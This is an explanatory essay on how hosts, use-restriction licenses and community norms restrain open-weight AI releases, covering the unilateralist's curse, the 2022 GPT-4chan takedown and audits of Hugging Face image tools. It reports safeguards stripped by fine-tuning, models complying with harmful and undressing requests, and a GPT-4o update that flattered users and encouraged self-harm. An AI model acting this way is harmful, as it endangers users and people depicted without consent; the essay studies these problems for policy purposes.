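# Platform moderation, use-restriction licenses and community norms as restraints on open AI model release

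## Open release and the unilateralist's curse

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, whatever its license says. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. A single party can decide to publish such a model, and nobody can reverse the release. A developer can withhold a model it thinks too dangerous to publish, but another company can publish a model of the same kind with minimal evaluation, as *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes.

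Short of legislation, three things can restrain a releaser, meaning any person or organization that publishes model weights. Hosts, the platforms that store models and serve them for download, can refuse a model or take it down. A license can forbid certain uses. Developers can also hold one another to norms about what not to publish. All three plausibly affect releasers who already lean towards caution, but it is much less clear that they affect the one most willing to take a risk. That releaser may be the only one who matters, for reasons that three Oxford researchers described in 2016 as the unilateralist's curse.

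### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A language or image model is a fairly short program plus a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs become useful, so the weights contain nearly everything the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Copying the finished weights costs about as much as copying any other large file.

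A company can let people use a model without giving them the weights. It runs the model on its own machines and answers requests through an app or a programming interface, so it can read the requests, filter the answers, ban an abusive customer or withdraw the model. It loses these controls when it publishes the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month from the host Hugging Face.

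Safeguards also hold up poorly once a model is published. Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can switch off a separate content filter. They can also remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. Casper and colleagues report that there are now thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

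Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, though some have tried. In 2024 Microsoft researchers published a language model, WizardLM 2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required toxicity test. By then, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. Runway took down its page for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator from 2022, but Comfy-Org's page, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, now offers an exact copy of the file. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, ranked by downloads the models that had appeared on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025.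 Two re-uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5 came second and fifth, and together they drew 3.5% of the downloads, more than DeepSeek-R1 in first place.

Open release can still be the right choice. Researchers can examine an open model in ways they can't examine a closed one, organizations can run it without sending sensitive data to a third party, and people with modest budgets can adapt it to languages that large developers neglect. Informed people therefore disagree about whether a given release will do more good than harm, and the curse arises from that disagreement.

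### Who takes part

The original developer trains a model from scratch, which very few can afford to do at the frontier. The maker of a derivative model alters somebody else's weights by fine-tuning, merging two models, or quantizing, which stores the numbers less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. If the alteration stops the model from refusing harmful requests, the result is an uncensored derivative. The developer and the maker of derivatives both count as releasers once they publish.

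A host stores models that others upload and makes them available for download. Hugging Face, the main host, holds more than two million models, and Civitai is a well-known host for image models. Users download and run these models, and can also become releasers by uploading altered copies, which requires little more than an account.

Much of what people download is no longer uploaded by established companies. Of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, Longpre and colleagues attribute 34% to uploaders with no affiliation and another 24% to international or online groups, compared with 17% to China and 16% to the United States. A restraint that works only on a few large firms therefore misses more than half of what people download, though much of what it misses is repackaged versions of those firms' own models.

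### One favorable estimate is enough

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group of agents, any one of whom can take a step that affects everybody. All of them care only about the common good, but none knows the step's true value, V*, which is the good it would do minus the harm. Each agent estimates V* with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero.

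Suppose V* is negative. Most of the agents will see this and hold back, but the step happens anyway if a single agent overestimates V* by enough. The more agents there are, the more likely such an error becomes. Even if the group's average estimate is quite accurate, it has no influence, because the highest estimate determines whether the step is taken. Auction theorists call the same pattern the winner's curse. The winning bidder is the one who most overestimated the value of the goods, and so tends to overpay.

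One of the paper's historical cases is the publication of how a hydrogen bomb works. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew this, and each kept it secret. Staff at the magazine *The Progressive* then worked out the mechanism and printed it because they judged that nuclear secrecy did more harm than spreading the knowledge would. It is debatable whether they were wrong. Thomas Austin, by contrast, was wrong to believe in 1859 that the dozen or two rabbits he brought to Australia could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits but had not.

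The arithmetic is short. Let pᵢ be the probability that holder i of a model wrongly favors releasing it, and let the holders err independently. All of them hold back with probability Π(1 − pᵢ), the product of their separate chances of holding back, so

P(at least one release) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ).

If 20 holders each independently have a 5% chance of wrongly favoring release, the chance that at least one of them publishes the model is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With five holders the chance is 23%, with ten it is 40%, and with fifty it is 92%. For a group of 20 to have the same 5% risk as a single holder, each member could err only about once in 400 cases.

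If the errors follow a normal distribution, a 5% error rate corresponds to a fairly clear-cut case, in which the release's true value is about 1.6 standard deviations below zero. In a closer case, where the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each agent errs 16% of the time. Four agents then have a roughly even chance of producing a release, and 20 agents have a 97% chance.

The model's assumptions fit AI developers only in part. The weakest is that the holders' judgements are independent. In a 2013 working paper version, *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, the same three philosophers concede that real agents are likely to share information. If all 20 holders relied on the same flawed safety test and erred together, the risk would be 5%, so 64% is best read as the upper end of a range. The model also assumes good motives, but companies also publish AI models to win customers or weaken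 a rival, which favours release even when nobody has misjudged the harm. Giving every holder the same 5% probability is another important simplification, because a single holder with pᵢ close to 1 brings the overall probability close to 1 whatever the others do.

For open weights the calculation applies twice. It applies first to the developers, perhaps a handful of companies, who hold a model with some dangerous capability and have not yet published it. Once one of them publishes, it applies again to everyone able to fine-tune the model, any of whom could release an uncensored derivative. This second group is so large that one person's caution hardly changes the odds. If a thousand capable people each have a 0.1% chance of releasing such a derivative, the chance of at least one release is 63%. The existence of thousands of models with disabled safeguards suggests that most open models already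 have an uncensored derivative.

Armstrong (2016) argues in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that treaties, regulators and drug trials already limit the curse in many fields, and that it matters most for small risks of extreme harm, poorly regulated areas and new technologies. Armstrong placed future AI, though not the AI of 2016, in all three classes. Bostrom and colleagues find the problem milder when someone can undo the act, but nobody can undo the release of model weights.

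### The principle of conformity

As a remedy, they propose a principle of conformity. An agent who is motivated by the common good and could act alone should become less likely to act, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. The principle also covers the reverse case, in which any one agent can spoil a project that needs everybody. There are three ways to follow it.

In collective deliberation, the agents share their data and reasoning before anyone acts, hoping to resolve their disagreement. This fails when the agents cannot identify one another, when the information itself is hazardous, or when they still disagree after a full exchange. OpenAI faced the first problem with its language model GPT-2. Its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) notes that the effect of one lab's decision often depends on what other labs publish, and that OpenAI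 was largely unable to learn how far others had got in replicating the model.

Meta-rationality requires no communication. The agent assumes that everyone else has judged the act less favorably, estimates its value on that assumption, and acts only if the value is still positive. A shrewd bidder makes a similar adjustment by bidding below their own estimate. Few people can do this calculation properly, and it requires guessing how many other agents there are.

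Under moral deference, an agent keeps its own beliefs but changes how it acts: "comply in action, defy in thought." The agent lets the group, one of its members, or an existing law or custom decide. If no vote is possible, the agent can imagine one and abide by the likely result.

On the paper's assumptions, restraint prevents most harmful acts and blocks few beneficial ones. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each agent in a group of four should act only if its estimate of the act's value exceeds one standard deviation of the error, whereas a lone agent would act on any estimate above zero. That threshold cuts the chance of a harmful act (one standard deviation below zero) from about 50% to 9%, while an equally beneficial act still goes ahead 94% of the time. In the example of the 20 holders, deference reduces the risk even more. Letting any one holder decide, even one chosen arbitrarily,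 cuts it from 64% to 5%, and a majority vote cuts it to below one in a billion. These figures assume that everyone complies, which is a lot to expect of holders who may not know of one another. The principle itself also faces serious objections, the first being that lone dissenters have done good.

Groups of scientists have managed something like it through agreements without the force of law. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. The moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. After two studies that some readers thought useful for making bioweapons, a group of journals agreed to screen papers for material prone to misuse.

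### Norms, hosts and licenses

Norms, hosts and licenses differ in who restrains whom and when. A norm relies on developers to restrain themselves before release, and its effect depends on how much they care what others in the field think.

A host can restrict someone else's release without their agreement. It can refuse an upload, disable access to a model it has been serving (removal), or require users to identify themselves, accept terms or get approval before they download (gating). Removal happens after publication, sometimes long after. The releaser can still take the files elsewhere.

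A use-restriction license lets people copy and modify a model but forbids listed uses. The releaser imposes these limits on the recipients, and they apply only once the recipients have the weights, so the license does nothing to stop the release itself. It may even encourage some releases, if a hesitant developer feels that a list of forbidden uses makes publication acceptable.

Of these restraints, only the community norm is conformity in the paper's sense, because the principle applies to an agent who could act and chooses not to. The 2013 version mentions a separate task, building institutions that make unilateralist situations rarer, and hosts belong there if anywhere. If the whole world had one host, a releaser would need its consent and could no longer act alone. But there are many hosts and a releaser needs only one to agree, so the hosts are themselves in a unilateralist situation.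 Bostrom and colleagues noticed that the problem recurs in the same way with national laws, because the country that thinks best of a project is the most likely to allow it.

A developer who drops a planned release out of respect for a host's rules is deferring to an existing institution, which counts as conformity. Dropping it because no host would carry the files does not count, since the developer had no other option. The two cases look alike from outside, so it is hard to tell whether a year with few releases is due to good norms or strict hosts.

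### Four things "restrain" can mean

People who argue over whether such measures work often have different results in mind. There are four:

1. *Preventing* a release: a holder who would have published the weights never does.
2. *Delaying* it: the holder publishes, but later than they otherwise would have.
3. *Narrowing its reach*: the weights are public, but fewer people find them, obtain them or manage to run them.
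4. *Attaching a cost*: the release or the forbidden use goes ahead, and somebody pays for it with a lost account, a lawsuit, a damaged reputation or extra work.

Prevention is the only one of the four that keeps the weights out of circulation for good, but its effect is easy to overstate. If one company withholds a model and a competitor releases an equivalent one eight months later, the first company has prevented its own release but only delayed open access to the capability by eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones. If that gap holds, a frontier developer acting alone delays open access by months, and a developer further back may not delay it at all.

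Withholding a model delays some groups more than others. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models how long different groups need to find a substitute, whether by stealing weights, training a copy on a hosted model's answers, buying access through middlemen or waiting for a foreign release. In the baseline case, well-resourced adversaries take 1.05 years on average and scattered defenders take 1.43. After one year, an adversary has a 61% chance of holding a substitute and a defender has a 50% chance, so withholding sets defenders back further. The rates are assumptions, and Commey does not conclude that release is therefore better. Withholding holds back opportunistic misusers almost completely, because they would never go to such trouble and have almost no other way to get a substitute.

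Removing a model from a hosting platform also puts up a significant barrier for many casual malicious users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but motivated ones can still find a copy that someone has stored or uploaded elsewhere. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on its staged release of GPT-2, similarly predicts an effect mainly on the low and middle ranges of malicious actors. Limiting a model's reach can therefore help where harm comes from large numbers of careless or opportunistic people, as with sexual deepfakes, but it helps far less where one capable group could do catastrophic damage.

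Penalties work by threatening something the releaser or user stands to lose. They can also prevent a release, since an undecided developer may drop the idea if a lawsuit or public dispute looks likely. But such threats deter a company with customers, staff and a reputation to protect far more than someone using an anonymous account that is easy to replace.

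## GPT-4chan: how a host removed a model in 2022

In June 2022 Hugging Face blocked all downloads of GPT-4chan, a language model that imitated posts from an especially hateful internet message board. The company worked out its position partly in public, on the model's discussion pages, which record its first decision, the objections and the reversal.

### The bots and the weights

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher with a popular YouTube channel, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI. He used a public dataset, *Raiders of the Lost Kek*, by Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues. The dataset contains 134.5 million posts written between June 2016 and November 2019 on /pol/, the "politically incorrect" board of the anonymous forum 4chan.

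Kilcher then connected the model to bots that posted on /pol/ as if they were people. Nine of them ran for 24 hours and wrote about 15,000 posts, by his count more than a tenth of everything on the board that day, according to Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022). The board's users took a few days to work out that they were dealing with bots. *Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) recounts that Kilcher then adjusted the bots and ran them again, bringing the total to about 30,000 posts.

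On 3 June he published a video about the experiment and released the weights on Hugging Face. His Reddit post, *This is the worst AI ever*, linked to the weights, the dataset, the code for running the model and a website where anyone could try it. He withheld the code for the bots, which he called "engineering-wise the hard part" in The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile with entirely predictable results* (2022). In the model card, its documentation, he warned that the model would very likely produce hate speech and advised against real-world use without strict limits.

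Running the bots and publishing the weights were separate acts, and much of the criticism concerned the bots. Researchers objected that Kilcher had experimented on people without their knowledge, and an open letter later that month condemned the model's "deployment". Hugging Face could do nothing about the bots, which had run on someone else's website and finished posting before the video came out. It controlled only whether other people could get the weights from its own site.

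### The argument on the model's page

Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face a few weeks before the release. The company was building a gating feature but had not finished it, and nobody asked him to wait, which a staff member later regretted. Hugging Face first restricted the model by switching off the demo on its page. This made little difference because Kilcher's own website also offered a demo and anyone could still download the weights.

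The main argument took place on 6 June in a thread called *Decision to Post*. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, opened it under the name KCramer. Cramer could understand training a model on 4chan and measuring its truthfulness, but objected to the 30,000 unfiltered posts and held Kilcher responsible for them.

Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a medical doctor and AI safety researcher, agreed about the bots but was more worried about the weights. Oakden-Rayner wrote that building and testing such a model was fine, but that not everyone should be able to download it. Bots running the model had already posted thousands of discriminatory comments on a forum popular with teenagers. Medical researchers have long shared risky material by requiring applicants to register, describe their study and sign an agreement. Applicants for the medical dataset MIMIC must also pass a course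 in research ethics. Oakden-Rayner wanted a similar system for GPT-4chan and for any later model that could do harm.

Kilcher answered that the bots were irrelevant to a page that only stored the model. He asked for one concrete harm that people could do with the weights but could not already do with GPT-2, GPT-J or a list of swear words.

It is reasonable to ask how much a release adds to what people can already do, but Kilcher's version of the test is too strict, because a model can make abuse easier without making any new kind of abuse possible. Andrey Kurenkov points out in The Gradient (2022) that Kilcher explained the method, supplied a model already tuned to produce hate speech and published code for running it. That saves a programmer with no background in AI several difficult steps. Kilcher conceded on Twitter that the effect was never exactly zero but doubted it was significant.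 He also told Vice that it was hard to make the model say anything targeted, which would limit its use for harassing particular people.

No critic in the thread cited a documented case of harm from the downloaded weights, but the model was only three days old, so this is weak evidence that it was safe. Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Vice that the demand for proof missed the point because the harm was so foreseeable.

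Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called the bot experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate" but initially said that the company had decided, after a lot of internal debate, to leave the model up. Kilcher had clearly warned people about the model's problems, and the demo was off. Delangue thought researchers could learn from how such a model performed and use it to study the 4chan text already in other models' training data.

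He also cited GPT-4chan's score on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It had slightly outscored GPT-J and GPT-3. This was a poor reason to keep the weights public. As The Gradient explains, all three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so a model could improve its score just by losing some of what it had learned. Kilcher maintained that he had meant to expose a flaw in the benchmark, and Vee accepts this as a real contribution to research. But he could have made the point while sharing the weights only with researchers who contacted him, as he did with the logs of the bots' conversations.

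The replies to Delangue were mostly critical. One user said that disabling the demo addressed the smaller danger, because demo visitors generate one text at a time while anyone with the weights can automate thousands. The user suggested that Hugging Face disable access until the gating feature arrived, if it was nearly ready. Another pointed out that people had already downloaded the model over a thousand times. Delangue then announced that the company had rushed out the gating feature and switched it on for GPT-4chan. By 7 June, he had told Vice that Hugging Face had blocked all downloads.

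Kilcher responded in a new thread, *Conditions for availability*, asking what he could do to get the model back. He would accept warnings, registration or an outright refusal. He disliked two proposed changes to the model card: a ban on all experiments with humans and a definition of misuse based on other websites' terms of service. He would accept even these as long as readers could see that they came from Hugging Face.

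Staff replied that they had weighed open, reproducible research against the spread of racist and sexist content that hurts people. They had first tried to settle the matter with Kilcher by changing the model card, but they ran out of time and judged that the harm outweighed the benefits of openness. Later in June they made the block indefinite. They wrote that they could see the research interest but could not find a license or form of gating that would ensure people used the model only for research.

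This was a much higher standard than in Delangue's first post, when warnings and a disabled demo were enough to keep the model online. By the end, the company wanted an assurance that gated access cannot provide, since any approved user can pass the file on.

### A decision without a rule

Hugging Face had almost no rules on which to base its decision. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, report that it had no content policy that fitted such a case and no trust and safety department like those that apply such policies at social media companies. Vee attributes the restriction to the site's terms of service, but the staff did not cite any of those terms when they explained their decision in the thread. The model's license gave no grounds for the restriction either, because Kilcher had chosen Apache 2.0, a permissive license that sets no limits on use.

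The company posted a notice on the blocked page saying that using the model to generate harmful content on websites that prohibit bots was a misuse. The wording resembles one of the changes Kilcher had resisted. It describes misuse by users without explaining why the upload itself was unacceptable.

Smaller questions were also unsettled. Kilcher asked whether the model card could link to another download source. A staff member replied that their "intuition" was no, since a link would defeat the purpose of the block, and asked a colleague for an opinion. Kilcher then asked whether he also had to remove the checksums, which let people verify a copy downloaded elsewhere, and a link to his project website, which might explain where to find the model.

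Because it had no rule to follow, Hugging Face could act within days, but its decision was also hard to predict and easy to dispute. One user objected that a model is a tool, like a knife, and that the company was policing thought. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter that supported the block, still asked whether banning a model built from an open model and an open dataset was acceptable. Hugging Face wrote a fuller content policy afterwards.

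### What the block restrained

The block came too late to prevent or delay the release. Hugging Face's best chance to do either had come weeks earlier, when Kilcher first got in touch. He might well have agreed to wait for the gating feature, since he later accepted conditions readily.

The removal narrowed the model's reach, but many people already had the weights. The Next Web reported over 1,000 downloads before the removal, and AI Business, in *AI community condemns YouTuber’s language model prank*, reported over 1,000 users. The Gradient's figure of over 1,400 downloads is the best estimate, because commenters were already quoting the lower number on 6 June, while the model was still available. This is a count of downloads, so the number of people may have been smaller.

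One of the downloaders soon uploaded the weights to the Internet Archive, a public digital library, and announced on Reddit that they were also available by torrent, a method of sharing files directly between users. The archive's record, *GPT-4chan Model* (2022), is timestamped 01:56 on 7 June. The user wrote in the Reddit announcement that Hugging Face required registration and might add more restrictions, so the copy was probably available before the full block began. The same record later appeared in two Hugging Face repositories. Somebody may have re-uploaded the archived model there, but the record alone does not prove that the repositories contained the weights.

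After the removal, getting a copy took more effort, which was a barrier mainly to people who were only curious. While Hugging Face hosted the model, a programmer could load it with a line of code. Afterward, users following oobabooga's *GPT-4chan*, the manual for a popular program for running models at home, had to download the model elsewhere, put the files in the right folder and fetch some missing pieces from GPT-J.

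The original page stayed up after Hugging Face blocked downloads. Staff had encouraged Kilcher to keep it public so that people could continue reading the discussion, and in November 2026 his Hugging Face profile still listed it, with a last update in August 2023. The company has called the block indefinite, and nothing in the listing suggests that it has restored the files.

Anyone who wanted such a model could also make another. GPT-J and the 4chan dataset both stayed public, and a copy of the dataset, kjj0's *4chanpol*, is on Hugging Face. Kilcher's project took about three months, according to The Gradient, but that included the bots, and the training itself need not take long. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes training one-billion-parameter models from scratch on ordinary web text mixed with varying amounts of the same 4chan data. Each run finished within 12 hours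 on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. That is at most 192 chip-hours, which would cost less than $600 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour. The comparison with GPT-4chan is rough. GPT-J is six times as large, but Kilcher was adapting a finished model, which usually takes far less computing than training one from scratch.

Several people have since trained similar models and put them on Hugging Face. kalq18's *llama4chan* is a version of Llama fine-tuned on the same /pol/ posts and released under a permissive license. frzr-labs' *Yotsuba* is a deliberate remake of GPT-4chan, based on the newer open-weight model Qwen 2.5 and more than two million /pol/ threads. frzr-labs grants access case by case to researchers, institutions and safety teams it can verify, and its license forbids posting the model's output in public. Hugging Face therefore hosts a successor to GPT-4chan under the kind of gate and license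 that its staff considered inadequate in 2022. *Yotsuba* scored almost eight points lower on TruthfulQA than the Qwen model it came from, which casts further doubt on GPT-4chan's result.

The block may have delayed these imitations. In *GPT4chan Series Release*, v2ray announced two models trained on other 4chan boards and said that nobody had made a serious attempt "for a long time" after the original. One builds on a Mistral model from January 2025, which suggests a gap of more than two years. But few people may also have wanted such a model, and those who did could still download Kilcher's.

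Kilcher lost some standing among researchers over the episode. He told The Verge that if he had to criticize himself, it would mostly be for starting the project at all, and that he would focus on work with more positive outcomes for the community. The video had 143,000 views by mid-June, making it his fifth most popular, though he earned no advertising money from it. Oakden-Rayner, one of his critics, received a stream of transphobic and other hateful messages, which Kilcher condemned.

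Kilcher was fairly cooperative. He contacted Hugging Face in advance, withheld the bot code and accepted that the host could refuse his model. The user who copied the weights to the Internet Archive said they did so because they thought the model should be allowed. The model had been downloaded more than 1,400 times, and one person with that opinion was enough to keep it in circulation.

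## What hosts forbid and what they leave online

Hugging Face's first terms of service, dated 31 May 2021, came a year before it blocked GPT-4chan. They required content to be lawful, not to mislead and not to violate anyone's rights. They also let the company remove anything at its sole discretion if it had "a concern". The company has since written much longer rules, which mix several tests for when a model should be removed. Much of what they appear to forbid is still online.

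### From "a concern" to a list

Gorwa and Veale traced the early revisions of Hugging Face's content policy. The version published in August 2022, two months after the GPT-4chan dispute, separated "human" content, such as comments, from "technical" content, such as models and datasets. It set guidelines for comments, but for models it offered only a public discussion where users could give feedback, with no principles for deciding which models could stay up.

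In June 2023 the company dropped this division and listed the content it restricted in any form, including hate speech, malware, sexual content made without the explicit consent of the people shown, all sexual content involving minors, and anything that "harms others" or infringes an applicable license. Staff would also consider a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people had used it. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presents consent as a core value in what users see and in how people's identities appear. The company expected users and model authors to settle most conflicts themselves, with staff "intervening only when necessary".

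The latest version of Hugging Face's content policy is dated 10 April 2025 and was still in place on 21 October 2026, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, which archives platforms' terms. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* reproduces the wording, which provides for immediate action against content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorized access to them, and against content that attempts to generate malicious code. The company can disable access to the content or suspend the uploader's account. According to ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation*, it can also act against things not on the list if developments in AI create new risks, so it has kept the broad discretion it had in 2021.

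Staff have milder options than removal. When users flag a model as high-risk, Hugging Face considers showing it less prominently, asking its owner to make it private, gating it or disabling access. Any user can also propose a "not for all audiences" label, which puts a warning in front of the model's page, but the label appears only if the model's authors accept it.

### Purpose, use and capability

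Gorwa and Veale distinguish three ways a host can judge a model. It can look at *intended* use, which is mostly clear from the title, description and model card. It can look at *realized* use, acting once it learns that people are misusing the model, whatever the maker intended. Or it can look at *potential* use, meaning what the model is capable of and how much harm that could do. These correspond roughly to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Under strict liability, a person is responsible regardless of what they intended or knew.

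Hugging Face's 2023 list switches between purpose, consequences and capability. "Designed" and "created for" refer to purpose, "harms others" refers to consequences, and "promotes" could refer to either. Capability has the smallest role. The clearest example of a capability rule in the current policy requires users to minimize, before uploading, the risk that content "could be used" to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas indexes that clause as a rule for Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

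The choice of standard matters a great deal in practice. Here is how each would treat three common kinds of upload:

| Upload | Stated purpose | Actual use | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| General image editor | Stays | Goes if the host can see that people mostly use it to undress others | Goes unless it has filters that work |
| Model imitating a named person | Goes only if its page advertises sexual images | Depends on what people make, mostly out of the host's sight | Goes, even if the person consented or the aim is satire |
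| Uncensored derivative with security uses | Stays unless its page advertises attacks | Stays until somebody traces an attack to it | Goes, even if defenders rely on it |

Which standards Hugging Face can apply to the image editor depends largely on where the model runs. Visitors to the company's "Spaces" pages run models in their browser using its infrastructure, so it could in principle inspect what they ask a model to do. For downloaded copies, only the purpose and capability standards are workable.

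Models of named people are common. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examines them using the metadata of thousands of model variants on Hugging Face and Civitai. Many such models can produce either an ordinary portrait or a sexual image of the same person, so if a host judges a model by its stated purpose, an uploader can keep the file online by describing it innocently.

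Hugging Face's 2023 list restricted content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented". This rule seems simple to apply, because the host would need to ask only whether the person agreed. Read literally, it would cover nearly every unauthorized model of a real person, including one of a politician used in satire. Hugging Face has not enforced it that strictly. The 5,000 models in the title of 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* are ones that users moved there after Civitai banned them.

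The uncensored derivative is the hardest of the three. The same model file that will write attack code for a criminal is also useful to a company testing its own defenses. A strict capability rule could also cover unaltered models. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic found that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, developed working exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

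Stated purpose is the standard that takes by far the least work to apply to millions of models, since a moderator only needs to read the page. It is also the easiest for a determined uploader to evade.

### Removing a singing Xi Jinping

Hugging Face removed models relating to Xi Jinping, China's leader, in 2022 and 2023. The 2023 cases involved voice models that, as far as Gorwa and Veale could tell from the disabled pages, let users produce audio of Xi singing whatever they liked. The company published a partly redacted takedown request, dated 22 August 2023, for one model. It published no request for a second, whose title alluded to Winnie-the-Pooh, a character Xi's critics use to mock him.

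Staff cited the license of the voice-conversion software behind the singing model and did not argue that the model was dangerous. The license prohibited illegal, religious and political activities. The model was political, so it breached the license, and Hugging Face's policy restricts content that violates an applicable license. It is unclear whether the complaint came from the software's developers, a government or somebody else.

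The clause let the company avoid a difficult judgment about harm, but the result was bad. Audio of Xi singing may break Chinese defamation law, but in many other countries it is ordinary satire, and international human rights standards protect such political expression. Hugging Face has no fixed list of licenses it will enforce. Whoever writes the license for one component can therefore restrict the political content of everything built with it, at least if the host chooses to enforce the license.

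GitHub, the main site for sharing software, handled a similar request differently. In January 2021 an industry association in Beijing asked it to remove speech synthesizers imitating Xi, arguing that they broke a Chinese law on content that harms national honor. GitHub apparently refused to remove them worldwide, and Gorwa and Veale found many of them still accessible from Europe.

A host that enforces every clause attached to a model will sometimes restrain people who pose little danger. The makers of the Xi models were risk-tolerant in a sense, but they mostly risked offending a government.

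### GitHub's rule on exploit code

GitHub had to decide what to do about hacking tools before model hosts did. In 2021 it removed code showing how to exploit four flaws in Microsoft Exchange, an email server. Hacking groups were already exploiting those flaws widely. Security researchers were angry because people in their field normally publish such code after the manufacturer has fixed the flaw, and testers use it to check whether systems are still vulnerable. They also distrusted GitHub's motives, because Microsoft had bought the site in 2018.

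GitHub then drafted a policy against malware "in support of ongoing and active attacks". After consulting its users, it adopted a narrower policy that prohibits attackers from using GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. Users may still publish dangerous tools. The policy restricts only how people actually use them, and only where GitHub can observe that use.

Hugging Face's rule on malicious code is broader, since it covers what content is designed for and what it attempts to generate. If Hugging Face adopted GitHub's approach, nearly all uncensored derivatives would stay up, because people download and misuse them elsewhere. The analogy between exploits and models is limited, though, because a published exploit usually targets one known flaw and loses its value as people install the fix, while a capable model can look for flaws in many programs and no software update will make it harmless.

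GitHub is stricter about sexually explicit media made with AI without the consent of the people shown. It now bans projects that are designed for, encourage or even suggest making such media. It considers how a project is configured and marketed, which sites it links to and what help its maintainers give, so a disclaimer is less useful. One long-running face-swapping project on GitHub had a disclaimer that it was not for "inappropriate content", yet some contributors created anonymous accounts to work on it, which is unusual because programmers use the site to build their reputations.

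Even when a host's rule is clear, enforcement can be incomplete. In 2019 GitHub quickly removed copies of an app that undressed women in photographs, but Gorwa and Veale found several copies that still appeared to be online in the fall of 2023.

### Image tools that undress people

AI Forensics, a European nonprofit, ran three tests of Hugging Face's Spaces in the summer of 2026. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026, *Unmoderated by Design*) first collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 tasks, then had a language model read the source code of the nearly 500 that produced images or video. Only 3%, about 15 Spaces, checked the finished images, and none checked users' prompts or uploaded pictures.

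That audit could have missed refusals trained into the models. The researchers therefore tested the models behind nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces, giving each a plain six-word prompt to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph, and seven complied. The sample is small, but these were among the first image editors a visitor would find. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that mainstream tools such as Gemini and ChatGPT refuse such requests.

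For the third test, AI Forensics set up image-editing Spaces of its own and logged what people submitted for a week. Visitors received an error message instead of an image. The Spaces were not advertised for sexual use, and they collected 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. A language model classified them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand:

- 73% of the submissions were sexual.
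- Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture, and 95% of those people were women.
- 6.7% of the sexual requests targeted a minor.
- Only 3.6% of requests involved a recognizable public figure.

These percentages work out to about 650 attempts to sexualize someone and about 50 sexual requests involving minors, in one week, on a few unadvertised pages. The researchers could not determine whether some of the people in the pictures were AI-generated.

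Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because other Spaces openly advertise sexual content, but it could also be too high. To protect privacy, they logged no accounts or addresses, so they don't know how many people were involved, and a user who reworded a request after the error message would count more than once. People whose requests ChatGPT has refused also have more reason to try an unmoderated Space than people who want to remove a background. The figure is therefore a poor guide to how people use image editors in general, but it is still strong evidence that many visitors to such Spaces want sexual images of people who have not agreed to them.

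Hugging Face reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in how some developers of image tools adopted safeguards and said it was working on the problem. It also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. Senator Maggie Hassan responded to both statements in a letter to Delangue, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). She asked whether the company had tried to filter prompts or scan outputs, what had prevented it, and how many tools it had removed, and requested answers by 20 August.

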